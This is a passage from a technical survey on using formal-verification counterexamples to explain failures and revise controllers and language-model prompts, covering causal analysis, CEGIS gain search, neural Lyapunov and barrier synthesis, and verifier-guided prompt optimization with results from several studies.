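[X ← ¬x⁰] ⇒ ¬φ

An event is a cause of an outcome φ if both happened and φ would not have happened had the event been different. For a counterexample, φ is the violation, and an event can be the value of one variable at one step. In the warehouse run, changing "person in the crossing" at step 3 removes the violation, and so does changing "robot in the crossing". The violation remains if any one of the other eighteen entries is changed and the rest of the table is left as printed.

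The basic definition fails when there are two sufficient causes. If Alice and Bob both throw rocks at a bottle and either rock alone would have broken it, neither throw counts as a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it. The same happens if two people walk into the crossing at step 3. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl refined the definition so that, roughly, the analyst can set Bob's throw aside and then ask whether the bottle would have broken without Alice's.

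This kind of analysis explains why the run violates the formula, which can save a lot of reading when the formula is complicated and the run has a hundred steps. But it doesn't identify the order at step 2, which an engineer would want to change. To find it, the engineer has to change the order and rerun the steps after it.

In 2006, Groce, Chaki and colleagues instead looked for a successful run as similar as possible to the failed one and reported the differences. For the warehouse, the most similar successful run is probably one in which the person stays in the aisle. That difference is a poor explanation of the failure, because the controller doesn't decide where people walk. Holding the person's movements fixed gives a better comparison, a run in which the robot waits at the stop line for one step. But waiting one step is the repair that fails as soon as somebody else comes along.

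### Explanations by language models

*FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) combines a causal search with a language model. The tool starts at the failure and repeatedly queries a commercial verifier for the signals that produced each value, going back 20 cycles by default. It builds a graph whose nodes are events, such as a signal being 0 at cycle 5. A language model then generates arguments for and against each event being suspicious, follows the most promising events through the graph and proposes a repair to the circuit. The verifier checks the repaired circuit.

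Bai and colleagues tested FVDebug on 38 hardware failures, using OpenAI's o3-mini, and compared it with two simpler methods. One gave the language model the counterexample, the code and the property directly. The other listed the events in chronological order, without the graph.

| Method | Explanation score | Failures repaired by the first fix | Failures repaired within five fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
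| Direct prompt | 0.783 | 23 of 38 | 25 of 38 |
| Events in order of time | 0.474 | 24 of 38 | 31 of 38 |
| FVDebug | 0.956 | 27 of 38 | 33 of 38 |

A language model scored the explanations by comparing each one with the known fault, while the repairs had to pass the verifier. The two measures don't agree well. The list of events produced much worse explanations than the direct prompt but slightly more repairs. FVDebug's advantage over the direct prompt also looks smaller when only first repairs are counted, since it fixed four more failures. A high explanation score is therefore weak evidence that the explanation will lead to the right revision.

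Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight failing traces from four circuit designs and graded its explanations by hand. An explanation counted as faithful only if it identified the right step, signals and kind of fault, and made no unsupported claims. With the original prompt, three of the eight explanations were faithful. All eight named the right signals, but only four gave the right step. The language model sometimes reported the step where the signals began to diverge instead of the step where the property failed.

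A better prompt raised the result to at least six of eight, and hints written for the two hardest cases raised it to eight. Part of this improvement came from giving the language model the failing step in the prompt, an answer it had often got wrong. This is sensible in practice because the verifier has already identified that step. In the warehouse run, an explanation needs to include both step 3, where the rule fails, and step 2, where the controller has to change what it does.

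Accuracy also depends heavily on the language model. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested language models' explanations of why a decision-making policy chose its actions, using a verifier to compute the correct answers. Across seven environments, a reasoning model passed 85 percent of the tests, a medium-sized language model passed 70 percent, and a model with a billion parameters scored below random guessing. All three models were openly available, and larger ones may do better.

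Software can catch some of these errors. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), a language model reconstructs the verifier's result from the explanation alone, and a program compares the reconstruction with the original. In one example, the program rejected "CounterPartyExposure" because the original had a lower-case p. A check this strict will catch an invented state or a wrong step number. It can't establish whether the explanation identifies the right component, since an explanation can quote every entry in the warehouse table correctly and still attribute a fault in the environment model to the controller.

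### How well people do it

In the Bosch survey, 30 of the 39 engineers who gave a rating found it at least slightly hard to understand why formal specifications were inconsistent. These included seven of the eleven who considered themselves experts.

Kaleeswaran and colleagues also ran an experiment with 13 engineers who had some experience with formal methods. The participants first worked with an airbag system's ordinary verifier output, in which the researchers had highlighted the inconsistent specifications. They then worked with an explained counterexample for a power steering system. A program had generated the explanation by listing the faulty components, translating the specifications into structured English, marking the erroneous state and giving the value the variable should have had there.

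| Task | Verifier output | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the faulty components | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Gave a correct fix | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The study had no control group, and every participant saw the explanation second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021) justifies the single group by the cost of engineers' time. Seven participants found the power steering system difficult and only two said so of the airbag system, which suggests that the explanation helped despite a harder task. Four of the 13 participants still had no correct fix when the explanation pointed to the erroneous state, which may be the most useful result for a refinement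 loop. Two participants said that finding the right change was still hard.

The VeriPlan study involved people with less technical experience. Lee and colleagues recruited 12 participants through university mailing lists and gave each two of three planning tasks: escorting patients through a hospital, cooking for a dinner party and scheduling a week. GPT-4 proposed the plans, and a verifier checked them against rules taken from the participant's request. Participants could correct the translated rules and use sliders to set how strictly each applied. They tried the full system, versions without the sliders or the rule correction, and GPT-4 alone.

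Participants rated the full system as better performing and more satisfying than GPT-4 alone, and more useful than any of the reduced versions. These ratings reflect their experience, so they don't show how many of the final plans were correct. Their behaviour is more informative. When they had no way to correct the rules the system had misunderstood, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts. One explained that every result would need checking by hand anyway.

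The sliders make it easy to relax a rule when the plan is at fault. In the hospital task, a counsellor must take three relatives to another room one at a time, without ever leaving certain pairs alone together. Lee and colleagues describe a user who, after several failed plans, sets the strictness of one hospital safety rule to 50 percent because the counsellor might be able to take two people at once. The original rules have a solution, so the plans were at fault. As in the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, the counsellor only has to bring one relative back partway through. One participant did discover the return trip from the system's suggestions and said they had never considered it.

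### Dividing the work

The strongest reason to keep a person in the loop is that some of the necessary facts are known only to people or can only be checked in the building. No analysis of the warehouse run can determine whether the rule should apply to the attendant. Without a person in the loop, somebody has to make that decision in advance for every run. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) describes an automated system in which one language model reads the counterexample and suggests changes to a temporal logic formula, and another makes them. The loop always revises the formula, so it can't correct an error in the environment model.

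Debugging by hand is also slow. Bai and colleagues cite estimates that debugging takes up nearly half of verification engineers' time, and a single counterexample can take hours or days. The Bosch results show that engineers make mistakes even with help. So it makes sense to automate the tasks that have a definite answer: checking that the run begins in an initial state, removing irrelevant values, computing the step at which the run leaves W, and replaying the run in a simulator. A person can then concentrate on how the real environment behaves and what the rule is for.

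A useful revision to the prompt states a general rule. In the warehouse example, the rule is to lower the barrier, enter when the crossing is empty, and raise the barrier after leaving. "Be careful at the crossing" is too vague because it gives the language model no condition to test, while "Wait one step at the stop line" is too narrow because it prevents only the run in the counterexample. The person who revised the prompts in the road example wrote at about the same level of detail as the general rule. A language model could draft such a rule once somebody has diagnosed the fault, and the verifier will check the resulting controller either way.

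If a language model drafts the diagnosis too, the person may start approving everything. One VeriPlan participant, describing GPT-4 without the verifier, said they might have just accepted its answer if they had been paying less attention. Yet ten of the 12 VeriPlan participants wanted the system to propose changes, and 11 of the 13 Bosch engineers thought a list of possible fixes would probably be useful. Neither study followed people through hundreds of suggestions, so neither measured how quickly their attention fades.

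A reviewer will probably think harder about "May the attendant be in the crossing while the robot is moving?" than about "Accept this change to the specification?", because the first question requires knowledge of the warehouse and the second is easy to approve quickly. The team can also record the answer to the first question and who gave it. A team that still relies on approvals could occasionally insert a diagnosis it knows to be wrong and count how often the reviewer accepts it.

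## Revising the controller by automated search

When the diagnosis shows the controller is at fault, a program can often revise it. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) stores every counterexample and proposes only controllers that handle all of them, so old violations do not return.

### One controller for every input

CEGIS looks for a single controller that works whatever happens:

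∃k ∀a φ(k, a)

Here k is a controller and a is everything it can't control, such as the load on a motor or a gust of wind. φ(k, a) is true if k meets the specification under a. The order of the quantifiers matters, because ∀a ∃k φ(k, a) would allow a different controller for each a, which helps only if a is known before the controller acts.

There may be infinitely many inputs, so a program can't try them all. CEGIS divides the problem between a learner, which considers only the finite set A of counterexamples found so far, and a verifier, which considers every input but only one controller:

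```
A := {}
k := any candidate
repeat:
    verifier: search for an input a with ¬φ(k, a)
    if it proves that there is none:
        return k
    add a to A
    learner: search for a candidate k with φ(k, a) for every a in A
    if it proves that there is none:
        return "no candidate works"
```

A stored counterexample has to apply to every candidate controller. The run in which the lift controller failed included that controller's own orders, which another controller might not give. The loop would therefore store only the environment's part, such as a bag blocking the door for two steps, and work out what each new candidate does in response.

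The learner also needs a defined set of candidates. Jha and Seshia note that a good restriction on this set, which they call a structure hypothesis, can be crucial for finding a solution quickly. Even if no candidate in the set works, a controller outside it might still succeed.

### Choosing a gain

Suppose a controller has to bring some quantity back to its target. Write x for the current error and x⁺ for the error one step later:

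x⁺ = ax − kx

Without control, each step multiplies the error by a. The designer knows only that a lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so the error might halve or grow by half. The controller subtracts k times the error, where k is a fixed number called the gain. The specification requires each step to reduce the error to at most 60 percent of its size. Since x⁺ = (a − k)x, this means

|a − k| ≤ 0.6 for every a in [0.5, 1.5]

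The candidates are the 21 gains from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. The loop starts with k = 0, and after each counterexample the learner takes the largest gain that remains.

| Round | Gain tried | Counterexample | What it requires of k | Gains left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a = 1.5 | between 0.9 and 2.1 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | a = 0.5 | between −0.1 and 1.1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | none | | |

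In round 2 the controller overcorrects. With a = 0.5 and k = 2.0, the next error is −1.5x, so it changes sign and grows by half. In round 3 the verifier has to check the gain of 1.1 over the whole interval. Checking the two ends is enough, because |a − 1.1| is largest at one of them. It is 0.6 at a = 0.5 and 0.4 at a = 1.5, so the gain passes with no margin. A gain of 1.0 would never leave more than half the error, but the specification doesn't require a margin and nothing in the learner favored that gain.

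Two counterexamples were enough because the verifier returned the most extreme values of a. For the gain 2.0 it could also have returned a = 1.3, which is a violation but rules out no other remaining gain. If the verifier kept returning such mild counterexamples, the loop would work down from 2.0 to 1.1 one gain at a time and need nine counterexamples instead of one. With a finite list of gains this only takes longer, but with a continuous range the loop might never finish.

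Suppose the designer wants each step to leave at most 40 percent of the error. The counterexample a = 1.5 then requires a gain between 1.1 and 1.9, and a = 0.5 requires one between 0.1 and 0.9. No candidate satisfies both, which proves that none of the 21 works. Trying only some of the gains would not have proved this. The two ranges don't overlap, so a finer list of gains wouldn't help. The designer has to accept a bound of at least 0.5, which k = 1.0 achieves, or let the controller measure a.

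A finite list of gains is fairly realistic, because a digital controller stores each number in a fixed number of bits. *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016) describes a CEGIS tool that accounts for the resulting rounding errors. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2017) adds a safety check. Its learner finds a controller that stabilises the system, a verifier checks whether the controller is also safe from every initial state, and any counterexample goes back to the learner.

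### Training a network on violating states

The specification in the gain example covered only one step, so checking one step was enough. A requirement that every run eventually settles at its target is harder to check because runs are infinite. Control engineers often prove it with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. For the gain 1.1, V(x) = x² is such a function because each step reduces V to at most 0.6², or 36 percent, of its previous value.

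For a system that moves continuously, let f(x, u(x)) be the velocity of the state x under the controller u. The conditions are that the target x = 0 is a resting point, that V(0) = 0, and that for every other state

V(x) > 0

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)) < 0

V̇ is the rate at which V changes along the run through x. Both inequalities concern one state at a time, so a counterexample is a single state instead of an infinite run. CEGIS can then search for u and V together, with the states in the role of a.

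Early versions searched for polynomial Lyapunov functions. *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) uses an existing, computationally intensive controller to show what to do at each counterexample, and each demonstration eliminates a set of candidate functions. But some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) represents the Lyapunov function as a neural network and trains it together with the controller.

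Their method starts from randomly chosen states x₁, …, x_N and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights and the controller's parameters to reduce the average violation:

L = (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

When training stops, a solver called dReal looks for a state that satisfies

‖x‖² ≥ ε ∧ (V(x) ≤ 0 ∨ V̇(x) ≥ 0)

This formula is the negation of the two inequalities, restricted to states outside a small ball around the target because numerical errors would dominate inside it. If dReal finds a state that satisfies the formula, the program adds it to the training set and trains again. If dReal reports that none exists, the inequalities hold everywhere in the chosen region outside the ball. dReal allows a small tolerance when it reports a solution, so some counterexamples are only near misses, but these are harmless as training data.

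For an inverted pendulum, a rod that has to balance upright, the method found a Lyapunov function valid for all states within a distance of 6 from the target. An older method based on polynomials certified only an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. Chang and colleagues list a learning time of 25.5 and a checking time of 0.6 for the pendulum, and 6,000 and 458 for a robot with two links and four state variables, without giving the unit. Learning took most of the time in both cases.

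*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a mistake in the published code for another of the examples, a vehicle that follows a circular path. The vehicle has to keep steering even when it is exactly on the path, but the code forces the steering to zero there. The target is then not a resting point, so the theorem doesn't apply. The solver's formula doesn't include the condition that the target must be a resting point, and it leaves out the small ball around the target where the fault would be most visible.

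A violating state can also be the fault of V alone. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a system with two state variables that is known to be stable:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂

If the candidate is V = x₁² + x₂², then at the state (3, 3), V̇ = 2·3·6 + 2·3·(−3) = 18. V is rising there, so the verifier would return this state as a counterexample. Yet the run from (3, 3) does reach the target. x₁ grows at first, but x₂ shrinks steadily, and once x₂ is below 1, x₁ shrinks too. This counterexample is therefore a reason to change V, not the controller. A learner that trains both networks together adjusts both, because it has no information about which one is at fault.

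### How far the method reaches

Li and colleagues tested a successor on systems with two to twelve state variables, training each controller five times from different random starts. They accepted weaker checks for the larger systems because formal verification became too slow.

| System | State variables | Successful runs | Strongest check passed | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 5 of 5 | Formal proof | 3.6 seconds |
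| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 5 of 5 | Formal proof | about 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 5 of 5 | A search found no violation | – |
| Quadrotor moving in space | 12 | 5 of 5 | Simulated runs reached the target | – |

The success rate is 100 percent in every row, but only the systems in the top two rows are proven to have no counterexample. For the planar quadrotor, the researchers also proved that runs never leave a certain smaller set, which took 58 hours. For the largest system, longer searches often still found counterexamples, although more than a million simulated runs all reached the target.

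The verifier is nevertheless much faster than dReal, which needed almost 25 minutes for the same pendulum. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), dReal ran for more than an hour without returning an answer in two of four trials on an inverted pendulum. Many recent methods therefore look for counterexamples with a gradient search, which starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses such a search instead of a slow solver during training. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) adds both kinds of counterexample to its training set. Using a gradient search is sensible because a violation is valid however the program finds it, and only the final proof requires the slow verifier.

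Li and colleagues also tested each stage of their method alone. The full method first trains the controller on states inside and outside the region from which it currently reaches the target, then uses counterexamples. When they skipped the first stage, none of the runs for the cart or the planar quadrotor succeeded, even by the weakest check. With only the first stage, all the simulated runs reached the target, but no controller passed the stricter checks. So adding counterexamples got a nearly working controller through those checks, but counterexamples alone couldn't produce a working controller from scratch.

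Chang and colleagues start from a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller calculated from a linear approximation of the system near its target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that joint training from random starts often fails, and they first train the network to imitate such a regulator. They also use network designs that guarantee the Lyapunov function V is positive, which leaves one inequality to verify instead of two.

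Hyperlyve produces formal proofs for systems with up to ten state variables, but it takes the controller as given and trains only V. It represents V with a piecewise-linear network. On each linear piece, the lowest value of V is at a corner, so the verifier can check positivity by evaluating the corners. ∇V is also constant on each piece, which simplifies the check that V falls. The whole loop took 77 seconds for an epidemic model with ten variables and 53 minutes for a robot arm with four variables and a neural controller, so the number of variables does not predict difficulty well.

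Checking piece by piece also yields many counterexamples at once. In an early round for one system with three variables, Hyperlyve and two other verifiers each found a counterexample in about two seconds. The others stopped there, while Hyperlyve checked the remaining pieces and had 221 counterexamples after twelve seconds. By a late round, only one was left. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that a spread of counterexamples makes better training data. That seems plausible, but they don't compare training on one counterexample with training on all of them.

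### Barriers, and a language model as the learner

A Lyapunov function shows that runs reach the target, but not that they avoid unsafe states on the way. To show that, engineers use a barrier function B, which is at least zero in every initial state and negative in every unsafe state. If B increases along a run whenever it equals zero, it can never become negative, so the run never reaches an unsafe state.

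Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, have a language model propose the barrier or Lyapunov function and, where the system needs one, the controller. In one of their examples, the state (x₁, x₂) starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). Both control inputs u₁ and u₂ have to stay between −1 and 1. The language model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²)

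u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

B is zero on the circle of radius 1. All the initial states lie inside the circle and all the unsafe states lie outside it. The inputs never exceed 0.5 in size. Three solver checks confirmed these facts, each by showing that no counterexample exists. The remaining condition is that B rises everywhere on the circle, where its rate of change is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

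On the circle, the two fractions add up to at least 1, the product term is at least −0.7, and the last term is never negative, so B rises at a rate of at least 0.3. The solver timed out after 30 seconds on this formula. A language model then wrote a proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and Lean accepted the model's third attempt.

The first candidate passed in this example, so the program had no counterexample to send back. When a candidate fails, the program sends the violating states to the language model, which writes a new candidate. The method verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, some of which involve no controller. When the model made only one proposal and received no feedback, the share verified was 17.1 percentage points lower. As with the driving tasks, part of the difference may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

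### Comparing the learners

| Learner | Must it respect old counterexamples? | What it can search | Main cost | What it means if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Yes | A list or template fixed in advance | Constraints that get harder as counterexamples accumulate | If the solver reports that none exists, no candidate works |
| Gradient training | No, a violation only adds to the loss | The weights of a network with a fixed design | Repeated training and a good starting controller | Nothing definite |
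| Language model | No, it may ignore them | Any formula or program it can write | Repeated generation and checking | Nothing definite |

A solver uses the stored counterexamples as constraints, so it cannot return a gain of 0.8 again once a = 1.5 has ruled it out. In gradient training, each counterexample contributes only a small part of an average loss. If one state among 500 violates a condition by 0.05, it adds 0.0001 to the loss, and training may leave that violation in place if doing so reduces the loss at other states. If a loss like that of Chang and colleagues reaches exactly zero, all the training states satisfy the conditions, but training may stop before then.

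Methods differ in which counterexamples they keep for later training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli keep every counterexample their verifier finds. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) adds 20 slightly altered copies of each, but its initial data set has 30,000 pairs of states, so even 21 copies have little influence on training. It allows up to 100 rounds, each with up to 100 passes through the data. Li and colleagues keep only the worst violations, up to a fixed number, so an old counterexample can drop out of the set and the violation can return unnoticed until the next check. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) gives two options, either growing the training set or adjusting the networks to reduce only the worst current violation, which needs no stored set.

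In the barrier example, the control inputs had to stay between −1 and 1 on the whole plane, and only constant polynomials do that. A solver with a template of polynomial controllers would have found nothing useful, while the language model wrote a fraction that meets this limit. Gradient training could also have met it, by passing the network's output through a function that levels off, but the controller would have been much harder to read and verify.

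A language model may also propose the same faulty controller twice. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that counterexamples help language models infer text patterns, but showing a model a counterexample doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the same fault. A program can catch repeated faults with little computation by testing each new proposal against all the stored counterexamples before it calls the verifier. Cao and colleagues already test proposals on sampled states, and adding the stored counterexamples to that test would take little work. In the gain example, a proposal of 0.8 would fail as soon as the program calculated 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. This test keeps controllers with known faults from reaching the verifier, but it doesn't help the language model find a better one.

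The learners can also be combined. A language model could propose the form of the controller and leave its constants open, and a solver could then look for constants that work on all the stored counterexamples. A proof that no such constants exist would rule out the whole form, which gives the language model much more information than one failed controller would.

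## Revising the prompt without a person

In the road and router examples, a person read every counterexample and rewrote the prompt. A program can also respond to a failed check by itself, and the main choice is how broadly to apply the correction.

The program can add the failure to the current conversation and have the language model repair the plan it just wrote. *ExVerus* (2026) describes this approach for proofs about programs. A language model works out specific values for which a proof fails and uses them to find the missing steps. The repair applies only to that proof, and the next task starts from the same prompt.

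Alternatively, the program can rewrite a reusable prompt, which affects every plan the language model later writes from it. Or it can change the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which affects the answers to other prompts too. In the warehouse example, if one plan in twenty leaves out the step that lowers the barrier, it makes sense to repair that plan. If most plans leave it out, the prompt or the weights should change, because otherwise the loop has to keep making the same repair on new tasks.

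### Asking for more detail

When the verifier rejects a controller, GLM2FSA's automatic mode prompts GPT-3 for the substeps of every step and builds a more detailed automaton from the answers, without correcting any instruction. It repeats this until the controller passes or the list of steps reaches a preset maximum number of layers. At that limit, Yang and colleagues consider the task impossible to represent as an automaton, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one language model's failure to write a suitable list.

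The example is crossing a road with no traffic light. GPT-3's first list of steps was to look both ways, cross if no cars were coming, and otherwise wait for them to pass. The environment model tested whether the pedestrian looked left and right, and the controller failed. GPT-3 then split "look both ways" into facing the road, looking left and looking right. It also split the crossing into substeps, which brought back an earlier mistake: after reaching the far side, the pedestrian checks for cars and may cross again.

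Most of the new detail is usually unnecessary, so the program prunes it. Starting at the deepest layer, it replaces one group of substeps with the step they came from and runs the verifier again. It restores the substeps if the controller fails, then tries the next group. In the road example, pruning also removed the faulty second crossing, but only because the specification happened not to need those substeps. A fault among the substeps for looking left and right could have stayed.

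The program uses only the verifier's verdict, not the counterexample, so it can't locate the failed step and has to expand them all. If every step has three substeps, four steps grow to 12 and then to 36, and pruning the result can take 16 more checks. More detail can supply a missing action, such as walking up to the crossing. It is less likely to fix the controller that crossed on red, which had every action it needed but tested the light too early.

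### Turning broken rules into criticism

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, rewrite the prompt itself. A language model writes a plan for a driving task and translates it into the input language of NuSMV, which checks it against a list of traffic rules. The loss is the share of rules that the plan breaks:

L = n_f / n_total

Here n_f is the number of broken rules and n_total is the total number of rules. A plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules has a loss L of 0.2 and a safety score, 1 − L, of 0.8.

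A second language model turns this result into written criticism of the prompt. The researchers call the criticism a textual gradient, because it plays the part that a gradient plays in training a neural network: it indicates which change should reduce the loss. The analogy is loose, since nobody calculates a derivative and nothing guarantees that following the advice will help. A third call to a language model, the optimizer, then writes the new prompt:

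new prompt = LLM_opt(old prompt, its context, criticism)

One prompt asks for the steps of the plan and another asks for their translation into NuSMV, so criticism has to reach the prompt that caused the problem. The software passes it back from the verifier, which has no prompt of its own, to the translation prompt and then to the prompt for the steps. If the language model wrote the plan one step at a time, the software also records which call produced which step. Keeping this record seems to matter, because LAD-VF's lead over a version built on TextGrad, an earlier textual-gradient method, was larger for plans written step by step. On the test tasks, LAD-VF scored 0.860 and the TextGrad version 0.650 with those plans, compared with 0.805 and 0.775 when a single query produced the whole plan.

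The experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write plans for a small wheeled robot. The optimizer revised the prompts ten times, and each round used 20 plans to calculate the loss.

Yang and colleagues show a prompt before and after this process. The first version included five of the traffic rules but listed only four variables: the action, pedestrians, oncoming cars and stop signs. The rules also mentioned traffic lights and cars from the left, which weren't on the list. The final version lists nine variables and replaces the rules with a fixed sequence of checks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding the missing variables. A person comparing the rules with the list would probably have noticed the gap, but the program found it without help, and anybody can read what it changed.

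### The test scores

| Method | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules pasted into the prompt | 0.156 | 0.013 |
| TextGrad version | 0.725 | 0.683 |
| Handwritten examples in the prompt | 0.825 | 0.800 |
| LAD-VF | 0.880 | 0.860 |
| LAD-VF with handwritten examples | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 0.978 | 0.978 |

Handwritten examples alone, without a verifier, came within 0.06 of LAD-VF. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

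The score of 0.013 is hard to believe as a measure of how well GPT-4o follows rules. One of the 15 rules requires the robot always to be stopping, driving forward, turning left or turning right. The NuSMV file allows no other action, so every plan that NuSMV can read satisfies this rule and scores at least 1/15, or 0.067. An average of 0.013 requires at least four-fifths of the plans to have scored zero, presumably because NuSMV rejected their files. The researchers don't give a cause, but a possible one is a rule about pedestrians on the right, which uses a variable that the baseline's prompt never declares. The optimized plan they print doesn't declare it either, so this can't be the whole explanation. In another of their tables, the same baseline scores 0.45 on 20 driving tasks, which is a more plausible starting point.

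This calculation assumes that the test used all 15 rules, which isn't certain. The text gives 15, but a table comparing different numbers of rules lists three as the default, also with a score of 0.860. The score was 0.668 with five rules and 0.710 with ten. If the main result is for three rules, LAD-VF does noticeably worse on longer lists.

In the abstract, the researchers report an improvement "from 60% to over 90%", but no table contains this change. Only LAD-VF with handwritten examples scores above 0.90, and the researchers give no starting score of 0.60 for it. LAD-VF scored 0.90 on the driving tasks with the 0.45 baseline, and 0.85 on a robot arm with a 0.60 baseline. An earlier fine-tuning study, which shares three researchers with LAD-VF, reports the same two percentages as the abstract. The table's 0.860 is therefore the safer figure to quote for LAD-VF on its own.

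### What one number leaves out

Suppose one prompt produces plans that turn right into the path of pedestrians, and another produces plans that never leave a stop sign. If each plan breaks one of 15 rules, both prompts have a loss of 0.067, even though the first has to add a check before turning and the second has to let the vehicle move. The language model that writes the criticism has to infer this difference from the plan and the prompt, although the verifier has already identified the broken rule and found a run that breaks it.

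Averaging the loss over several plans hides more detail. A loss of 0.2 over 20 plans could mean that every plan breaks the same three rules, or that 16 plans are perfect and NuSMV can't parse the other four. The first problem requires changing the prompt's driving instructions, and the second requires changing its formatting instructions.

The count also depends on how someone divided the requirements into rules. Four of the 15 rules forbid turning right in front of a car coming from the left, in slightly different circumstances, while only one forbids driving forward when a pedestrian is present. A plan that ignores cars when turning right can lose 4/15, and a plan that drives at a pedestrian and stops later can lose as little as 1/15, so fixing the right turn would reduce the loss four times as much.

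Most of the rules restrict movement, so a plan whose only action is to stop satisfies 13 of the 15 if neither light is green at the start, as in the baseline plan that the researchers print. It breaks only the two rules that require the robot to set off eventually, one on a green light and the other at a clear stop sign. Its score is 0.867, slightly above LAD-VF's 0.860.

The optimized prompt also favors stopping, since "Stop" is the only action its sequence of checks orders. However, the optimized plan that Yang and colleagues print does turn and drive forward. They present it as satisfying every rule, but the printed version drives forward on a red light if a car is oncoming and there is no stop sign or pedestrian. Either the complete file excludes that situation or the listing contains a mistake.

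*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows the same weakness in a different score. One formal specification in the paper, for a Java method that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters, permits too few inputs and too many outputs. It scores 0.36 on a standard completeness measure and only 0.39 after the inputs are fixed, and neither score shows which part is still wrong.

### Giving the optimizer the full record

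Some newer systems give the model that revises the prompt much more information. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, a language model that can run tools and edit files, to improve the program around another language model, including its prompts. The agent can open the code, scores and execution traces of every earlier attempt, and in the most demanding task it read a median of 82 files per round. A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens (pieces of text) of such records, while the earlier methods the paper lists worked with between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step.

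On a text classification task, Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the feedback:

| What the agent received | Median accuracy of its proposals | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Full access, including traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Summaries added almost nothing to the median. If the same is true in verification, a program that converts counterexamples into short criticisms may discard the useful part. But the traces in this experiment recorded ordinary runs of a classifier, not violations of a specification, so the experiment can't show how much a counterexample would help.

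Misu and colleagues tested a method closer to LAD-VF. They used GEPA, an optimizer that reads records of its attempts and diagnoses the failures in words, to improve prompts for writing specifications of Java methods. GEPA also received the verifier's errors, sorted by type, and a score with partial credit: 0.3 for a specification with one verification error, 0.1 for several, and 0 for a syntax error. GPT-4o wrote both the specifications and the new prompts.

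On one benchmark, the weakest of three starting prompts improved from 47 to 55 verified tasks out of 118 (39.8 to 46.6 percent). On a larger benchmark, it gained less than one percentage point. A prompt with worked examples gained slightly on the larger benchmark but fell from 46.6 to 44.1 percent on the smaller one, and GEPA found no improvement for the third prompt. No optimized prompt beat the best handwritten one on either benchmark. Detailed feedback may therefore help most when the starting prompt is badly written, as LAD-VF's first prompt, with its missing variables, probably was.

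A full counterexample can also be too long for a language model to use well. Besides removing irrelevant values, *CIll* describes an interface through which the model requests specific signals, so the whole trace never has to fit into the prompt. The coding agent in Meta-Harness searches its files in a similar way.

Detailed feedback can also cause overfitting. *HALLMARK* (2026), which applies GEPA to a prompt for checking citations, warns that an optimizer shown individual failures can easily write details of those examples into the prompt. A driving prompt could likewise end up with an instruction that fits only one junction in the training tasks. Testing on tasks not used in the optimization should expose this.

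The scores are also noisy. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent optimizing a question-answering prompt re-evaluated its best candidate, and the score fell by 4.2 points. An optimizer that keeps the prompt with the highest of ten noisy scores will tend to pick one that was partly lucky. LAD-VF, which uses 20 plans per round, has the same problem. If individual plan scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the gap between LAD-VF and the handwritten examples.

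### Changing the weights instead

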